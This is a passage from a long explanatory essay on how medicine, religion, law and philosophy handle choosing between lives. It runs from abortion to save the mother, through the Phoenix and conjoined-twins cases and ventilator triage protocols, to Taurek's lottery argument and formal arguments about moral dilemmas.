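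MaterCare International, an organisation of Catholic obstetric professionals, accepts inducing labour before viability as treatment for the woman when her womb is infected and both lives are at risk. In his reply to MaterCare, McCarthy extends his ban to induction before viability, even in this situation. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Save Them Both* also calls inducing birth before viability a form of direct abortion. The woman at 21 weeks could therefore receive different care from two doctors who both mean to follow Catholic teaching.

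### Jewish and Islamic law

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, puts the mother's life first until most of the fetus has emerged. When a labour goes wrong, according to Ohalot 7:6 as translated in Jacob and Zemer, *The fetus and fertility*, the fetus is to be cut up in the womb and taken out limb by limb, "because her life precedes its life". This operation is much like the one the Holy Office refused to approve. After most of the fetus has emerged, nobody may touch it, because one person's life does not override another's. The medieval commentator Bartenura, whose notes accompany the text in *Mishnayos Oholos Perek 7 Mishnah 6*, took the turning point to be the emergence of most of the head.

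Jewish authorities have given two reasons for the rule. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, held that a fetus is not yet a *nefesh*, a full person, until it comes out into the world. Other authorities treat it as a pursuer, someone who threatens a life and whom others may kill to stop. The American rabbi Freehof likewise describes the unborn child as an assailant in his summary of the law. The reason affects when the rule permits killing the fetus. If the fetus is not yet a person, a grave threat to the woman's health might be enough, but if it is a pursuer, it has to be endangering her life.

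In the Talmud, the later commentary on the Mishnah, Rav Hisda challenges the pursuer argument by asking why the infant would stop being a pursuer when its head appears. The reply is that the woman is then "being pursued from Heaven", meaning that the danger comes from nature and not from an attacker. But this was equally true before the head appeared. Although Rashi's reason avoids the problem, it makes personhood depend on how far the birth has progressed, and Foot thought it absurd that a few minutes or hours could so radically change a baby's status. The line does have the advantage of being visible to a midwife.

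In Islamic law, many jurists hold that the soul enters the fetus 120 days after conception, and they restrict abortion much more tightly after that. A widely held modern position still permits it if the pregnancy would otherwise kill the woman. Mahmud Shaltut, who led the al-Azhar mosque and university in Cairo from 1958, defended this as the lesser of two harms. He argued that the woman is the origin of the fetus and has an established life, with duties and people who depend on her. An earlier Syrian jurist, Ibn Abidin, refused to let anyone cut up a living fetus to save its mother. He reasoned that her death was only a conjecture, and that one may not kill a human being on a conjecture. Modern prognosis weakens this objection when a woman's heart is failing, but not when doctors only suspect an infection.

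### The woman's body and the woman's decision

Most of these positions depend heavily on what a fetus is. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to avoid that question by granting, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person with a full right to life. She then asked readers to imagine waking up in hospital connected to a famous violinist with failing kidneys. His admirers have kidnapped you because only your blood can save him, and he will die if you unplug yourself within nine months. Thomson thought you may unplug yourself, because the violinist's right to life does not give him a right to use another person's body.

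If staying connected to the violinist would also kill you, disconnecting is even easier to justify. Thomson also addressed third parties, such as doctors, who say they cannot choose between two innocent people. Suppose Jones has put on Smith's coat, and both need it to keep from freezing. Refusing to choose between them is not impartial, because the coat belongs to Smith, just as a pregnant woman's body belongs to her.

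Under Thomson's argument, you may disconnect yourself from the violinist, but you may not kill him if he survives. Likewise, once a fetus can live outside the womb, the argument supports delivering it early but not killing it.

Critics reply that most pregnant women were not kidnapped, and that a woman who chose to have sex bears some responsibility for the fetus's need. That may matter when the burden is an ordinary pregnancy. It matters much less here, because a woman who accepts the risk of pregnancy has hardly agreed to die of sepsis. British and American courts do not make parents give a kidney even to a child they chose to have. McCarthy objects more fundamentally that the baby has a right to be in the womb, so removing it evicts it from the one place where it belongs. He quotes the philosopher Helen Watt's view that a pregnant woman's duty not to withdraw support is absolute. Anyone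 who accepts that will not be persuaded by the violinist argument. But this duty would require pregnant women to make a sacrifice that we ask of nobody else, and McCarthy defends it mainly by appealing to the special nature of pregnancy.

Other writers put less weight on ownership and more on who decides. *Reviewing the womb* (Romanis, Begović and colleagues, 2020) argues that talk of "maternal–fetal conflict" misdescribes most cases. The woman usually cares more about the baby than anyone else does, and the disagreement is often between her and professionals who think they know better. Her consent is essential because nobody can reach the fetus except through her body. On this view, a woman at 21 weeks may end the pregnancy or wait, and the doctors who thought it their job to stop women taking risks were overstepping.

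This rule means a doctor doesn't have to rank two lives. But the woman's consent covers what doctors do to her, and it takes a further argument, such as Thomson's or Rashi's, to show that it also permits what they do to the fetus. The rule can't be applied when she is unconscious, and it works poorly when relatives are pressing her or when, as some Swedish obstetricians suspected, doctors have played down the risks.

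### One patient or two?

Whose life comes first may depend on who counts as a patient. *Maternal–Fetal Surgery* (Begović, 2021) compares the main views on this, using operations that repair a fetus's spine before birth. If the woman is the only patient, only her decision counts, which matches the law in many countries. But that is an odd way to describe an operation that carries risks for both her and the fetus when only the future child stands to benefit medically. If the fetus is a patient too, the surgery makes sense, but some ethicists fear that doctors will come to see the fetus as the more important patient. The Australian obstetrician whose colleagues thought of the woman's skin as a "barrier" described something similar.

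The American ethicists Frank Chervenak and Laurence McCullough proposed a compromise. Before viability, the fetus becomes a patient only if the woman presents it for care and if treatment is likely to do it more good than harm. She can also withdraw that status. Once the fetus is a patient, doctors owe it beneficence, and they owe the woman both beneficence and respect for her autonomy. Critics complain that the proposal gives doctors no guidance on balancing these duties when they conflict. After viability, the woman can no longer withdraw the status, even though the fetus is still inside her, which suggests that its standing never depended wholly on her choice.

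Susan Mattingly, another ethicist, noticed that regarding the fetus as a second patient may strengthen the woman's position. While doctors regard the fetus as part of her, they can tell themselves that treating it is for her own good. If it is a separate patient, she is like a living donor, whom doctors may ask for help but may not force. Begović favours treating the woman and fetus as one interdependent unit and recognising the fetus as a patient only in a very limited way. None of these models includes a rule for whom to save when a doctor can save only one, and in the best-known modern case both sides believed there were two patients.

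### The Phoenix case

In October 2009, a 27-year-old Catholic woman with four children and pulmonary hypertension learned that she was seven and a half weeks pregnant. Her lung specialist estimated that she had about a 50% chance of dying if she continued the pregnancy and advised her to end it, but she chose to continue. On 3 November, at 11 weeks, she entered St. Joseph's Hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, with the right side of her heart failing and too little blood reaching her organs. Her doctors told her that her risk of death was now close to 100%.

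The hospital's ethics committee, which included Margaret McBride, a nun and hospital administrator, had to decide whether Catholic rules allowed a termination. It concluded that a termination would not be a direct abortion. On 5 November doctors scraped out the contents of the woman's womb in a procedure called dilation and curettage, and she survived.

Thomas Olmsted, the Bishop of Phoenix, judged that the hospital had directly killed a child, and told McBride that she had incurred excommunication by consenting. He wrote in his *Statement in Response to Abortion Performed at St. Joseph's Hospital* (2010) that "An unborn child is not a disease." Later, in December 2010, he also withdrew the hospital's right to call itself Catholic, citing the abortion and other matters, including contraception and sterilisation under a health plan its owner helped to run. In his statement on that decision,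 printed in full in Catholic Online's *Bishop Olmsted of Phoenix Declares St. Joseph's Hospital No Longer Catholic* (2010), he described a healthy baby and a mother with a disease that the doctors should have treated.

At the bishop's request, the hospital's owner commissioned a second opinion from the theologian Therese Lysaught. Her report, Dignity Health's *Moral Analysis of an Intervention Performed at St. Joseph's Hospital* (2011), reached the opposite conclusion. Lysaught argued that the fetus was already dying, because a woman in that condition cannot supply it with oxygen, so nobody was choosing one life over another. She also argued that the danger came from the placenta, whose hormones were increasing the volume of blood the woman's heart had to pump. The death of the fetus alone would not have helped the woman, since a placenta can keep working for weeks after a fetus dies, so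 the death was not the means of saving her.

The bishops' national committee on doctrine had already commented, without formally ruling on the case. USCCB's *The Distinction Between Direct Abortion and Legitimate Medical Procedures* (2010) contrasts a surgeon who removes a cancerous womb with a doctor who recommends an abortion because pregnancy is straining a woman's organs. The surgeon treats the diseased organ itself, while the abortion relieves the strained organs only by removing the pregnancy, so the committee calls it a direct abortion. This second example closely resembles the Phoenix case. *Threat of Imminent Death* (Magill, 2022) records that the Catholic Health Association nevertheless judged that the Phoenix procedure complied with the bishops' directives. A writer in the Catholic magazine America (2010) put a similar case to people in Catholic health care, and all of them said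 they would approve, including a nurse practitioner who said it "wouldn't be an abortion."

The dispute is partly about facts. Bishop Olmsted called the baby healthy and Lysaught called it terminal. The medical record supports Lysaught, because a fetus at 11 weeks could not have outlived its mother. But Olmsted's conclusion did not depend on the baby's health, since the 1884 ruling on craniotomy already covered a fetus that would die whatever happened. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, his letter to the hospital's owner did not deny that the procedure was necessary to save the woman.

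They disagreed about how to describe the act. Lysaught's argument about the placenta is ingenious, but McCarthy points out that the placenta grows from the embryo and is genetically the baby's, which makes scraping it away hard to distinguish from attacking the baby. Lysaught's case would also have been weaker if the fetus could have survived a few weeks more. Foot's approach reaches the same result much more simply, because how the death comes about does not matter to her when the fetus is certain to die. The hospital's president, Linda Hunt, gave roughly that reason in the National Catholic Reporter's *Phoenix bishop removes hospital's Catholic status*, saying that when doctors cannot save both patients, "we will always save the life we can save". McBride was reconciled with the Church by December 2011, and the hospital did not regain its Catholic status by admitting that it had been wrong.

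### Law as a rule written in advance

The Phoenix committee had two days to decide about one patient, whereas legislators have to describe the danger in general terms, for patients they will never see. A law that permits abortion above some level of risk sets a threshold, as the 38 °C fever test does, and doctors have to decide which side of it a patient falls on.

England and Wales set a low threshold for abortion. Romanis and colleagues explain that a fetus there has no legal personality until birth, although the criminal law gives it some protection. Under the Abortion Act 1967, two doctors may approve an abortion before 24 weeks if continuing the pregnancy carries more risk to the woman's health than ending it. There is no time limit if her life is at risk or she faces grave permanent injury, and in an emergency one doctor is enough. The woman at 21 weeks could end her pregnancy without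 anyone having to prove that she was dying. She could also refuse treatment. In 1998 the Court of Appeal held that a hospital had acted unlawfully by performing a caesarean on a woman with severe pre-eclampsia at 36 weeks, because she was competent and had refused.

In 1983, Ireland amended its constitution to recognise that the mother and the unborn had an equal right to life. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that this permitted abortion only where there was a real and substantial risk to the woman's life, as distinct from her health. Many Catholic opponents of new legislation argued in 2013 that no exception was needed, because life-saving treatment is not abortion. Glackin and Mills reply that this is true only by definition, and that doctors still have to know which operations will lead to a police investigation.

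The distinction between life and health is hardest to apply when an infection is just beginning. In October 2012 Savita Halappanavar, a 31-year-old dentist, went into a Galway hospital with an unavoidable miscarriage at 17 weeks. She asked for a termination, but staff refused while the fetus had a heartbeat, and she died of sepsis a week after arriving. The health service's inquiry found that staff had monitored her badly and missed signs of infection, and that their interpretation of the law was a material contributory factor. Irish voters repealed the amendment in 2018. The law that followed allows abortion before viability when there is a risk to the woman's life or of serious harm to her health, and drops the viability limit in an emergency.

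In the United States, the answer has depended on the state since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. The states that ban nearly all abortions make an exception to save the woman's life, but the wording varies, and several leave out serious harm to her health or define it narrowly. A federal law also requires hospitals to stabilise emergency patients. In June 2025 the Trump administration withdrew guidance that this could include abortion, but the law remained in force.

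Texas has struggled to clarify the vague medical exception in its abortion ban. A doctor there who performs an illegal abortion can go to prison for life. The ban excepts a woman whose life-threatening condition puts her at risk of death or serious damage to a major bodily function, but it does not specify how likely that harm must be. In 2023 legislators added a legal defence for doctors who treat ruptured membranes before viability, but it helps them only once they have been accused. In 2024 the state's highest court said that the danger need not be imminent, and legislators added that to the statute in 2025 through the Life of the Mother Act.

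### What vague exceptions do to the timing of care

After Texas banned abortion once there was a fetal heartbeat, Nambiar and colleagues (2022) followed 28 women at two Dallas hospitals who had serious pregnancy complications, mostly ruptured membranes, at 22 weeks or earlier. The hospitals waited to intervene until a woman's condition became an immediate threat to her life. This took nine days on average, and 57% of the women suffered a further serious complication.

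That group is small and has no comparison group of its own. But the figure is close to the 60% among women who chose to wait in the three-hospital American study, where the figure for those who ended the pregnancy was 33%. The simplest explanation is that the law exposed all the women to the risks of waiting, including those who would have chosen not to wait.

A larger set of records supports this. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2025 that the rate of sepsis among women who lost a pregnancy in the second trimester in Texas hospitals rose by more than half after the heartbeat ban took effect. There were 67 cases of sepsis among these women in 2021 and 99 in 2023. Hospital records cannot show why any particular doctor waited, but a delay in emptying the womb would be expected to cause more infections.

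The National Catholic Bioethics Center disagrees, at least about deaths. It predicts that maternal mortality will not rise in states with abortion bans, and notes that Ireland had some of the world's lowest figures when abortion was illegal there. But thousands of Irish women travelled to England for abortions every year. Mortality figures are also not a sensitive measure of harm, because deaths are rare and the figures leave out women who survive an infection but lose their womb.

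A vague law can also affect a case its exception was never written for. In February 2025 Adriana Smith, a 30-year-old nurse in Atlanta, was nine weeks pregnant when blood clots in her brain left her brain dead. Georgia bans most abortions once fetal cardiac activity begins, at about six weeks, and gives the fetus some of a person's legal rights. Smith's mother said the hospital told the family that the law required it to keep Smith's body on life support until the fetus could be delivered, and that the family had no say.

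There was no longer a woman's life to weigh against the baby's, so the question was whether doctors could use her body for another's benefit without her consent or her family's. On Thomson's view, they needed permission. Someone who thinks a fetus has a right to be in the womb could conclude that they didn't.

The legal dispute was narrower, and concerned whether the law required life support after brain death. Georgia's attorney general, Christopher Carr, said through his office that it did not, because withdrawing life support is not an act "with the purpose to terminate a pregnancy". On this reading, the statute follows the doctrine of double effect, since the fetus would die but nobody would intend its death. Ed Setzler, the state senator who had sponsored the law, backed the hospital's reading instead. Surgeons delivered a boy weighing 0.82 kg by emergency caesarean on 13 June, and doctors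 withdrew Smith's life support four days later. The boy was still in hospital in December.

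## How is the choice made when two patients have equal claims?

Arguments about pregnancy keep returning to what a fetus is. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal had to choose between two patients whose status was not in doubt, because both had been born. The court called them Jodie and Mary to protect their family's privacy.

### The conjoined twins

Jodie and Mary were born in Manchester on 8 August 2000, joined at the pelvis. According to the medical evidence in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), the published report of the Court of Appeal case, each twin had her own brain, heart and lungs. But Mary's brain was severely malformed, her heart barely pumped and she had almost no working lung tissue. She was alive only because an artery connected her to Jodie, whose heart pumped blood around both bodies.

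The hospital's doctors expected that strain to make Jodie's heart fail within three to six months, which would kill both girls. If they separated the twins in a planned operation, Jodie had about a 6% chance of dying and could expect a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. If they waited to operate until an emergency, Jodie's risk of dying rose to about 60%. Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital that gave a second opinion, put Jodie's risk from the surgery at 1 or 2% and thought the twins might live joined together for many months or even a few years.

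Their parents, Roman Catholics from Malta, refused the operation. They believed that everyone has a right to life and could not agree to kill one daughter to save the other. They also feared that Jodie would be disabled and that their remote home island could not provide the care she would need. They had seemed willing to accept surgery if Mary died first.

The hospital asked the High Court for permission to operate. Mr Justice Johnson gave it, reasoning that the surgeons would only be withdrawing Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may lawfully stop feeding some patients. He also thought her few remaining months would be worth nothing to her. The three appeal judges rejected the comparison with withdrawing treatment, because the surgeons would have to cut into Mary's body. They still allowed the operation, for somewhat different reasons.

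Lord Justice Ward accepted that the operation was against Mary's interests. The twins' equal rights to life could not settle the case, so he compared what the operation would do for each of them. He judged it the lesser evil because it would give Jodie the prospect of a normal lifespan and only bring forward a death that Mary could not escape. He still had to explain why the operation was not murder. In English law, people intend a death if they foresee it as a virtually certain result of their actions, so the surgeons would intend Mary's death however much they regretted it. Ward thought the doctrine of double effect could not justify the operation when the good effect went to one patient and the bad effect to another.

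Ward gave two other reasons. The first was that the doctors had a duty to each twin and could not fulfil both, so the law had to let them choose. The second was that Mary, though blameless, was killing Jodie. He compared Mary to a six-year-old boy shooting people in a school playground. The boy is too young to commit a crime, but others may kill him to protect his victims. This argument is close to the pursuer argument in Jewish law and has the same weakness, since the threat came from nature.

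Ward's position on the duty to Jodie is also hard to follow. He wrote that nobody could have criticised the hospital for respecting the parents' refusal and letting both girls die. But he later concluded that the doctors had a legal duty to save Jodie, and asked why failing to operate would not count as killing her.

Lord Justice Brooke relied on the defence of *necessity*, which excuses breaking the law to prevent something worse. English courts had refused to apply it to murder since 1884, when two shipwrecked sailors were tried for killing and eating their cabin boy. The judges in that case asked who could decide that such a killing was necessary, and how anyone could measure the value of one life against another. Brooke thought these worries did not apply here, because Mary's condition already meant she would die early, and such operations were so rare that doctors could nearly always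 ask a court first. He also concluded that the operation would prevent an irreparable evil, do no more than was needed, and cause no harm out of proportion to the harm it avoided.

Lord Justice Robert Walker also accepted necessity, but he argued that the operation would be good for both twins. Its purpose was to separate them, and Mary would die because her body could not sustain her. In his view, separation would give her "even in death, bodily integrity as a human being". This is the least convincing of the three judgments, because Mary would have had a body of her own for only a few minutes, under anaesthetic.

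The surgeons operated in November. Mary died, and Jodie survived and went home the following June.

The Archbishop of Westminster, Cormac Murphy-O'Connor, had told the court that nobody may save one person by a lethal assault on another. The philosopher Graham McAleer likewise objects that the judges found ways to justify deliberately killing an innocent child. Gates recalls in *The court's role in life and death decisions* that, while he was representing Mary, a commentator compared her position to being on death row.

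Other Catholic writers defended the operation. America's *Heart and Soul* (2000) argued that the working heart and lungs belonged to Jodie, so Mary was in effect on life support from her sister. The essay was wrong to say that Mary had no heart, but its argument requires only that her heart could not keep her alive. Thomson made much the same point about the violinist. *Is It Ethically Permissible to Separate Conjoined Twins?* (2017) also defends the operation, on the grounds that the surgeons intended to benefit Jodie and only tolerated Mary's death.

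Foot's argument about a doomed fetus also supports the operation, provided the hospital was right that the twins had only months to live without it. If Great Ormond Street's prognosis was right instead, the operation may have taken years of life from Mary, much more than the judges assumed. Refusing to operate still could not have saved her, because she would have died when Jodie did.

Ward limited the ruling to cases in which one patient's continued existence will soon kill the other, and only the other could ever live independently. Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, doubts that surgeons could rely on the ruling even in such cases, and thinks they might have to defend themselves before a jury. If the twins had shared one good heart that surgeons could have given to either, none of the three judgments would have helped to choose between them, because each depended on Mary having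 no future of her own.

### Five rules for one ventilator

Hospitals face that harder choice when they run short of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who cannot. *Triage* means ranking patients for treatment when not all can be treated in time. If a ventilator is free, giving it to one patient does not involve attacking another, so the Archbishop's objection does not apply. Doctors still need a reason to prefer one patient, and ethicists have proposed five main rules:

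- **Most lives saved:** treat the patient whose chance of survival the ventilator will raise the most.
- **Most life-years:** multiply that gain by the number of years the patient could then expect to live. Some organ-allocation formulas include a version of this.
- **Worst off first:** treat the sickest patient or, on another reading, the one who has had the fewest years of life.
- **First come, first served:** treat whoever arrived first.
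- **Lottery:** give everyone the same chance.

Now take three invented patients who will all die without the hospital's last ventilator.

| Patient | Age | Order of arrival | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Further years if the patient survives | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 70 | Second | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Ravi | 35 | Third | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Joan | 55 | First | 20% | 15 | 3 |

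The ventilator goes to Helen if the hospital wants to save the most lives, to Ravi if it wants to save the most life-years, and to Joan if it goes by order of arrival. If the hospital puts the worst off first, it chooses Joan if that means the sickest patient and Ravi if it means the youngest. A lottery gives each of them a one in three chance. Over ten such choices, the hospital would save an average of eight patients by always choosing the one with Helen's odds of survival, and five by drawing lots.

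Treating the sickest first works well in an ordinary emergency department, where the others can safely wait, but when there are too few ventilators, it gives one to the person most likely to die anyway. Counting life-years disadvantages older people and anyone whose life is likely to be short because of disability or poverty. Going by order of arrival ignores need and favours people who live near a hospital or fall ill early in an epidemic. It is also the default if doctors never take a ventilator away from someone using it.

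### How pandemic protocols scored patients

Most American protocols for Covid-19 combined several of these rules and relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It scores each of six organ systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain) from 0 to 4, and a higher total means a sicker patient. Doctors devised it in the 1990s to describe how ill groups of patients were, and only later used it to choose between individuals.

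The University of Pittsburgh's model hospital policy, based on a framework that Douglas White and Bernard Lo published in 2020, converted the SOFA total into 1 to 4 points. It added 2 points for a serious underlying illness likely to shorten the patient's life, or 4 if the patient would probably die within a year anyway. Patients with 1 to 3 points went into the top priority group. Within a group, younger patients came first, and a lottery settled remaining ties. New York's 2015 guidelines based priority only on short-term survival and used random selection within each priority group.

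Suppose that Helen and Ravi need the same ventilator. Helen has a SOFA total of 5 and serious heart disease, and Ravi has a total of 8. The Pittsburgh and New York policies both start from the SOFA total. Pittsburgh gives Helen 1 point for her total and 2 for her heart disease, and gives Ravi 2 points for his total. They share the top group, and Ravi gets the ventilator because he is younger. In New York, Helen's lower SOFA total puts her in a higher group than Ravi, so she gets the ventilator.

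SOFA scores also don't predict deaths very accurately. In 2021, Raschke and colleagues checked the scores of 675 American patients with Covid-19 pneumonia, taken just before they went onto ventilators. When comparing a random patient who died with a random patient who survived, SOFA correctly identified the one who died 59% of the time, and age alone did so 66% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. SOFA is more accurate across intensive care patients as a whole, but a triage team has to compare people who are all ill enough to need a ventilator.

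The errors also differ by race. Also in 2021, Ashana and colleagues examined the records of about 113,000 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals. SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients. In a simulation, this wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority group. Part of the problem was creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. Black Americans have higher rates of chronic kidney disease, so a long-standing problem can raise their scores as if it were a new organ failure. Leaving creatinine out reduced the racial error. Hospitals seldom formally activated these protocols, so most of the evidence comes from simulations like this one rather than from patients who were refused a ventilator.

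The wording of triage protocols often disadvantages disabled people. An older Alabama plan listed severe intellectual disability among the possible reasons for refusing a ventilator, until federal civil rights officials intervened in April 2020. SOFA can disadvantage disabled people less obviously, because it assesses the brain with a coma scale that gives points for speech. Someone who has never been able to speak, but is fully awake and follows instructions, can get 2 SOFA points for not speaking. If the rest of the body adds 5, the total is 7 instead of 5. At Pittsburgh, that would raise the patient's priority points from 1 to 2, and more points mean lower priority. Federal agreements with several states later required hospitals to adjust for such disabilities.

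In March 2020, national authorities in England instructed hospitals to assess all adults on a frailty scale that scores people by how much help they need with daily life. Within days, after protests and the threat of a lawsuit, the authorities said doctors should not use the scale for younger people or those with stable long-term disabilities.

### What Germany's Constitutional Court ruled

In June 2020, nine disabled people complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the lack of federal rules on triage put them at risk of discrimination, according to Human Rights Watch's *German Court Orders Protection of People with Disabilities in Triage Decisions* (2022).

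The court largely agreed in *The legislator must take effective measures* (December 2021). The intensive-care doctors' association had issued guidelines that forbade ranking patients by disability but treated frailty and other serious illnesses as signs of a poor outlook. The judges feared that doctors would assume a disabled patient was less likely to recover. They held that parliament had to act, and that doctors could consider only a patient's chance of surviving the current illness. The court added that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but that parliament could still set criteria for allocating scarce treatment.

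Ward drew a similar distinction when he claimed to weigh what the operation would do for each twin rather than what each twin was worth. The German version is easier to defend because it excludes everything after the patient's recovery. Ward counted Jodie's prospect of a normal life in her favour, which is much closer to comparing the worth of the twins' lives.

Parliament passed a triage law in December 2022, known as section 5c. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) describes its main rules:

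- Only the current, short-term chance of survival counted, and doctors could not consider disability, age or frailty.
- Two experienced intensive-care doctors generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- Doctors could not take treatment from a patient who already had it and give it to someone else.

If all three invented patients were waiting, this law would have given the ventilator to Helen. But if Joan had arrived an hour earlier and was already on it, she would have kept it, even though Helen's odds were four times as good. The law therefore maximised survival only among waiting patients and otherwise followed first come, first served. Under New York's guidelines, by contrast, doctors were to reassess patients after 48 hours and could withdraw a ventilator from someone who was not improving. Removing Joan's ventilator to save Helen would be easier to justify if only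 the odds mattered. But Joan would then die because of something the doctors did to her for another patient's benefit, which raises the Archbishop's objection to the twins' operation again.

Fourteen doctors challenged the law with the support of a doctors' union. The court declared section 5c void in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. The law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and under the German constitution only the states, not the federal parliament, could make such a rule. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether the rule itself was acceptable, and its 2021 ruling still requires lawmakers to protect disabled people.

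Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) complained that the court had ordered "the legislature" to act in 2021 and then, four years later, found that it had no power to do so. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed the outcome, arguing that doctors must make these decisions case by case and that no statute can settle them. But the 2021 ruling responded to evidence that doctors' case-by-case judgements can unintentionally disadvantage disabled people.

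In its *Positionspapier zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse* of April 2026, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, called on the states to agree on uniform rules. It wants to restore the ban on taking treatment away. It also goes further than the court did, saying that nobody should compare patients' chances of surviving when each has a real one. Helen, Ravi and Joan might then all qualify. The paper gives no method for choosing among them, and the obvious candidates are order of arrival and a lottery.

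### The case for a lottery

The American philosopher John Taurek gave the best-known argument for a lottery in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, six people are dying and you have one dose of a drug. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin. A hospital could face the same choice if one patient needed its only ventilator for five weeks and five others needed it for a week each.

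Taurek first supposed that the drug belongs to David. If David takes it himself, he wrongs nobody, even though five people die. Taurek inferred that each outcome is worse for those who die in it, and that the five deaths are not simply a worse outcome that everybody has a duty to prevent. He argued that the losses don't add up to one larger loss, because nobody suffers five deaths. Each of the six stands to lose everything, so a stranger who cares equally about them all should give each the same 50% chance.

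Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, replied in 1978 that what people may do for themselves is a poor guide to what others should do. A person may be entitled to save their own arm instead of someone else's life, but a bystander who can save only the arm or the life should save the life. Similarly, David may be allowed to keep his drug even though a stranger ought to give it to the five.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed a different reply, which does not require adding up losses. Suppose you can save either Ann or Bob, and you toss a coin because their claims are equal. Then you learn that Carol is with Bob and that you could save them both. If you still toss the coin, Carol can complain that you treated her as if she weren't there. To take her claim seriously, you have to let it break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that Carol's claim breaks the tie only in combination with Bob's,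 since on its own it would only equal Ann's. If he is right, the argument brings back the adding up it was meant to avoid. A defender of Taurek can also say that the coin toss does take account of Carol, because it gives her a 50% chance of living.

A third reply is based on what the six would have agreed to in advance. If none of them knows who will need the whole dose, each has a five in six chance of being in the larger group. A rule of always saving the five therefore gives everyone an 83% chance of survival, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Taurek accepted a similar argument for public services. He thought a coastguard captain might have to rescue the larger group if the people who relied on the boat had agreed to that policy.

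This seems the best argument for counting numbers in a hospital that everyone pays for, but it depends on people not knowing whether the rule will help them. Someone with a chronic lung disease may know well before an epidemic that she would need a ventilator for longer than other patients, or would be less likely to survive on it. The rule puts her at a disadvantage from the start. The German complainants were in much the same position.

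Some philosophers propose a weighted lottery as a compromise, in which the five have a five in six chance of getting the drug and David has a one in six chance. Someone who did not know which of the six patients she would be would have a 72% chance of survival. The lottery saves about 4.3 people on average, compared with five if the drug always goes to the larger group. Whether giving David a chance justifies that difference depends on how much a chance is worth to someone who then loses the lottery.

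Choosing by lottery who lives has some support in law and medicine. In 1842 an American court tried a sailor, Alexander Holmes, for throwing passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that drawing lots was the fair way to choose victims among people in equal positions. In the winter of 2021–22 the Pittsburgh hospital network UPMC gave out a scarce antibody treatment for Covid-19 by a lottery weighted to give people from deprived neighbourhoods better odds.

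The better doctors can predict who will survive, the more lives are lost by drawing lots instead. For Helen, Ravi and Joan, a lottery would lead to three extra deaths in every ten such choices, because the odds of survival were far apart and the doctors knew them exactly. If doctors have only a SOFA score, and it ranks patients little better than a coin toss does, a lottery would lead to far fewer extra deaths and would avoid the racial errors that Ashana and colleagues found.

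## Can every available option be wrong?

A doctor can use a lottery to decide who gets the last ventilator without ranking the patients, but she may still wrong those who lose. If her duties to two patients form a moral dilemma in the strict sense, with neither duty overriding the other, she does something wrong whichever patient she treats.

Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross held very different ethical theories, but all assumed that a sound moral theory rules out situations in which every option is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have challenged that assumption only in the last sixty years or so. The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus was one of them. Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor who ought to save each of two patients in equal need but cannot save both.

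This isn't yet a contradiction. "She ought to save the first patient" contradicts "it is not the case that she ought to save the first patient", and nobody has claimed the latter. People who deny that moral dilemmas exist have to add principles about duty to derive a contradiction. They have two main arguments.

### Two arguments that dilemmas are impossible

A stands for saving the first patient, B for saving the second, and X for any act. O means "the doctor ought to", C means "she can", and ¬ means "not". The *agglomeration argument* is named after the principle in line 5, which combines two duties into one joint duty.

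| Line | In symbols | In words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | She ought to save the first patient | The dilemma |
| 2 | OB | She ought to save the second patient | The dilemma |
| 3 | ¬C(A & B) | She cannot save both | The dilemma |
| 4 | OX → CX | If she ought to do something, she can do it | "Ought implies can" |
| 5 | (OA & OB) → O(A & B) | If she ought to do each, she ought to do both | Agglomeration |
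| 6 | O(A & B) | She ought to save both | Lines 1, 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O(A & B) → C(A & B) | If she ought to save both, she can | Line 4 |
| 8 | ¬O(A & B) | It is not the case that she ought to save both | Lines 3 and 7 |

Three claims together lead to a contradiction: that moral dilemmas exist, that "ought" implies "can", and that duties agglomerate, meaning that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, concludes that we have to give up one of them.

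The *consistency argument* starts from the same dilemma but uses different principles. The symbol □ means "necessarily", and Y is a second act.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | OA, OB, ¬C(A & B) | She ought to save each patient and cannot save both | The dilemma |
| 4 | □¬(A & B) | Necessarily, she does not save both | Line 3 |
| 5 | □(B → ¬A) | Necessarily, if she saves the second, she does not save the first | Line 4 |
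| 6 | □(X → Y) → (OX → OY) | If doing X necessarily involves Y, and she ought to do X, she ought to do Y | Inheritance |
| 7 | OB → O¬A | If she ought to save the second, she ought not to save the first | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | O¬A | She ought not to save the first patient | Lines 2 and 7 |
| 9 | OX → ¬O¬X | No act is both required and forbidden | Consistency |
| 10 | ¬O¬A | It is not the case that she ought not to save the first patient | Lines 1 and 9 |

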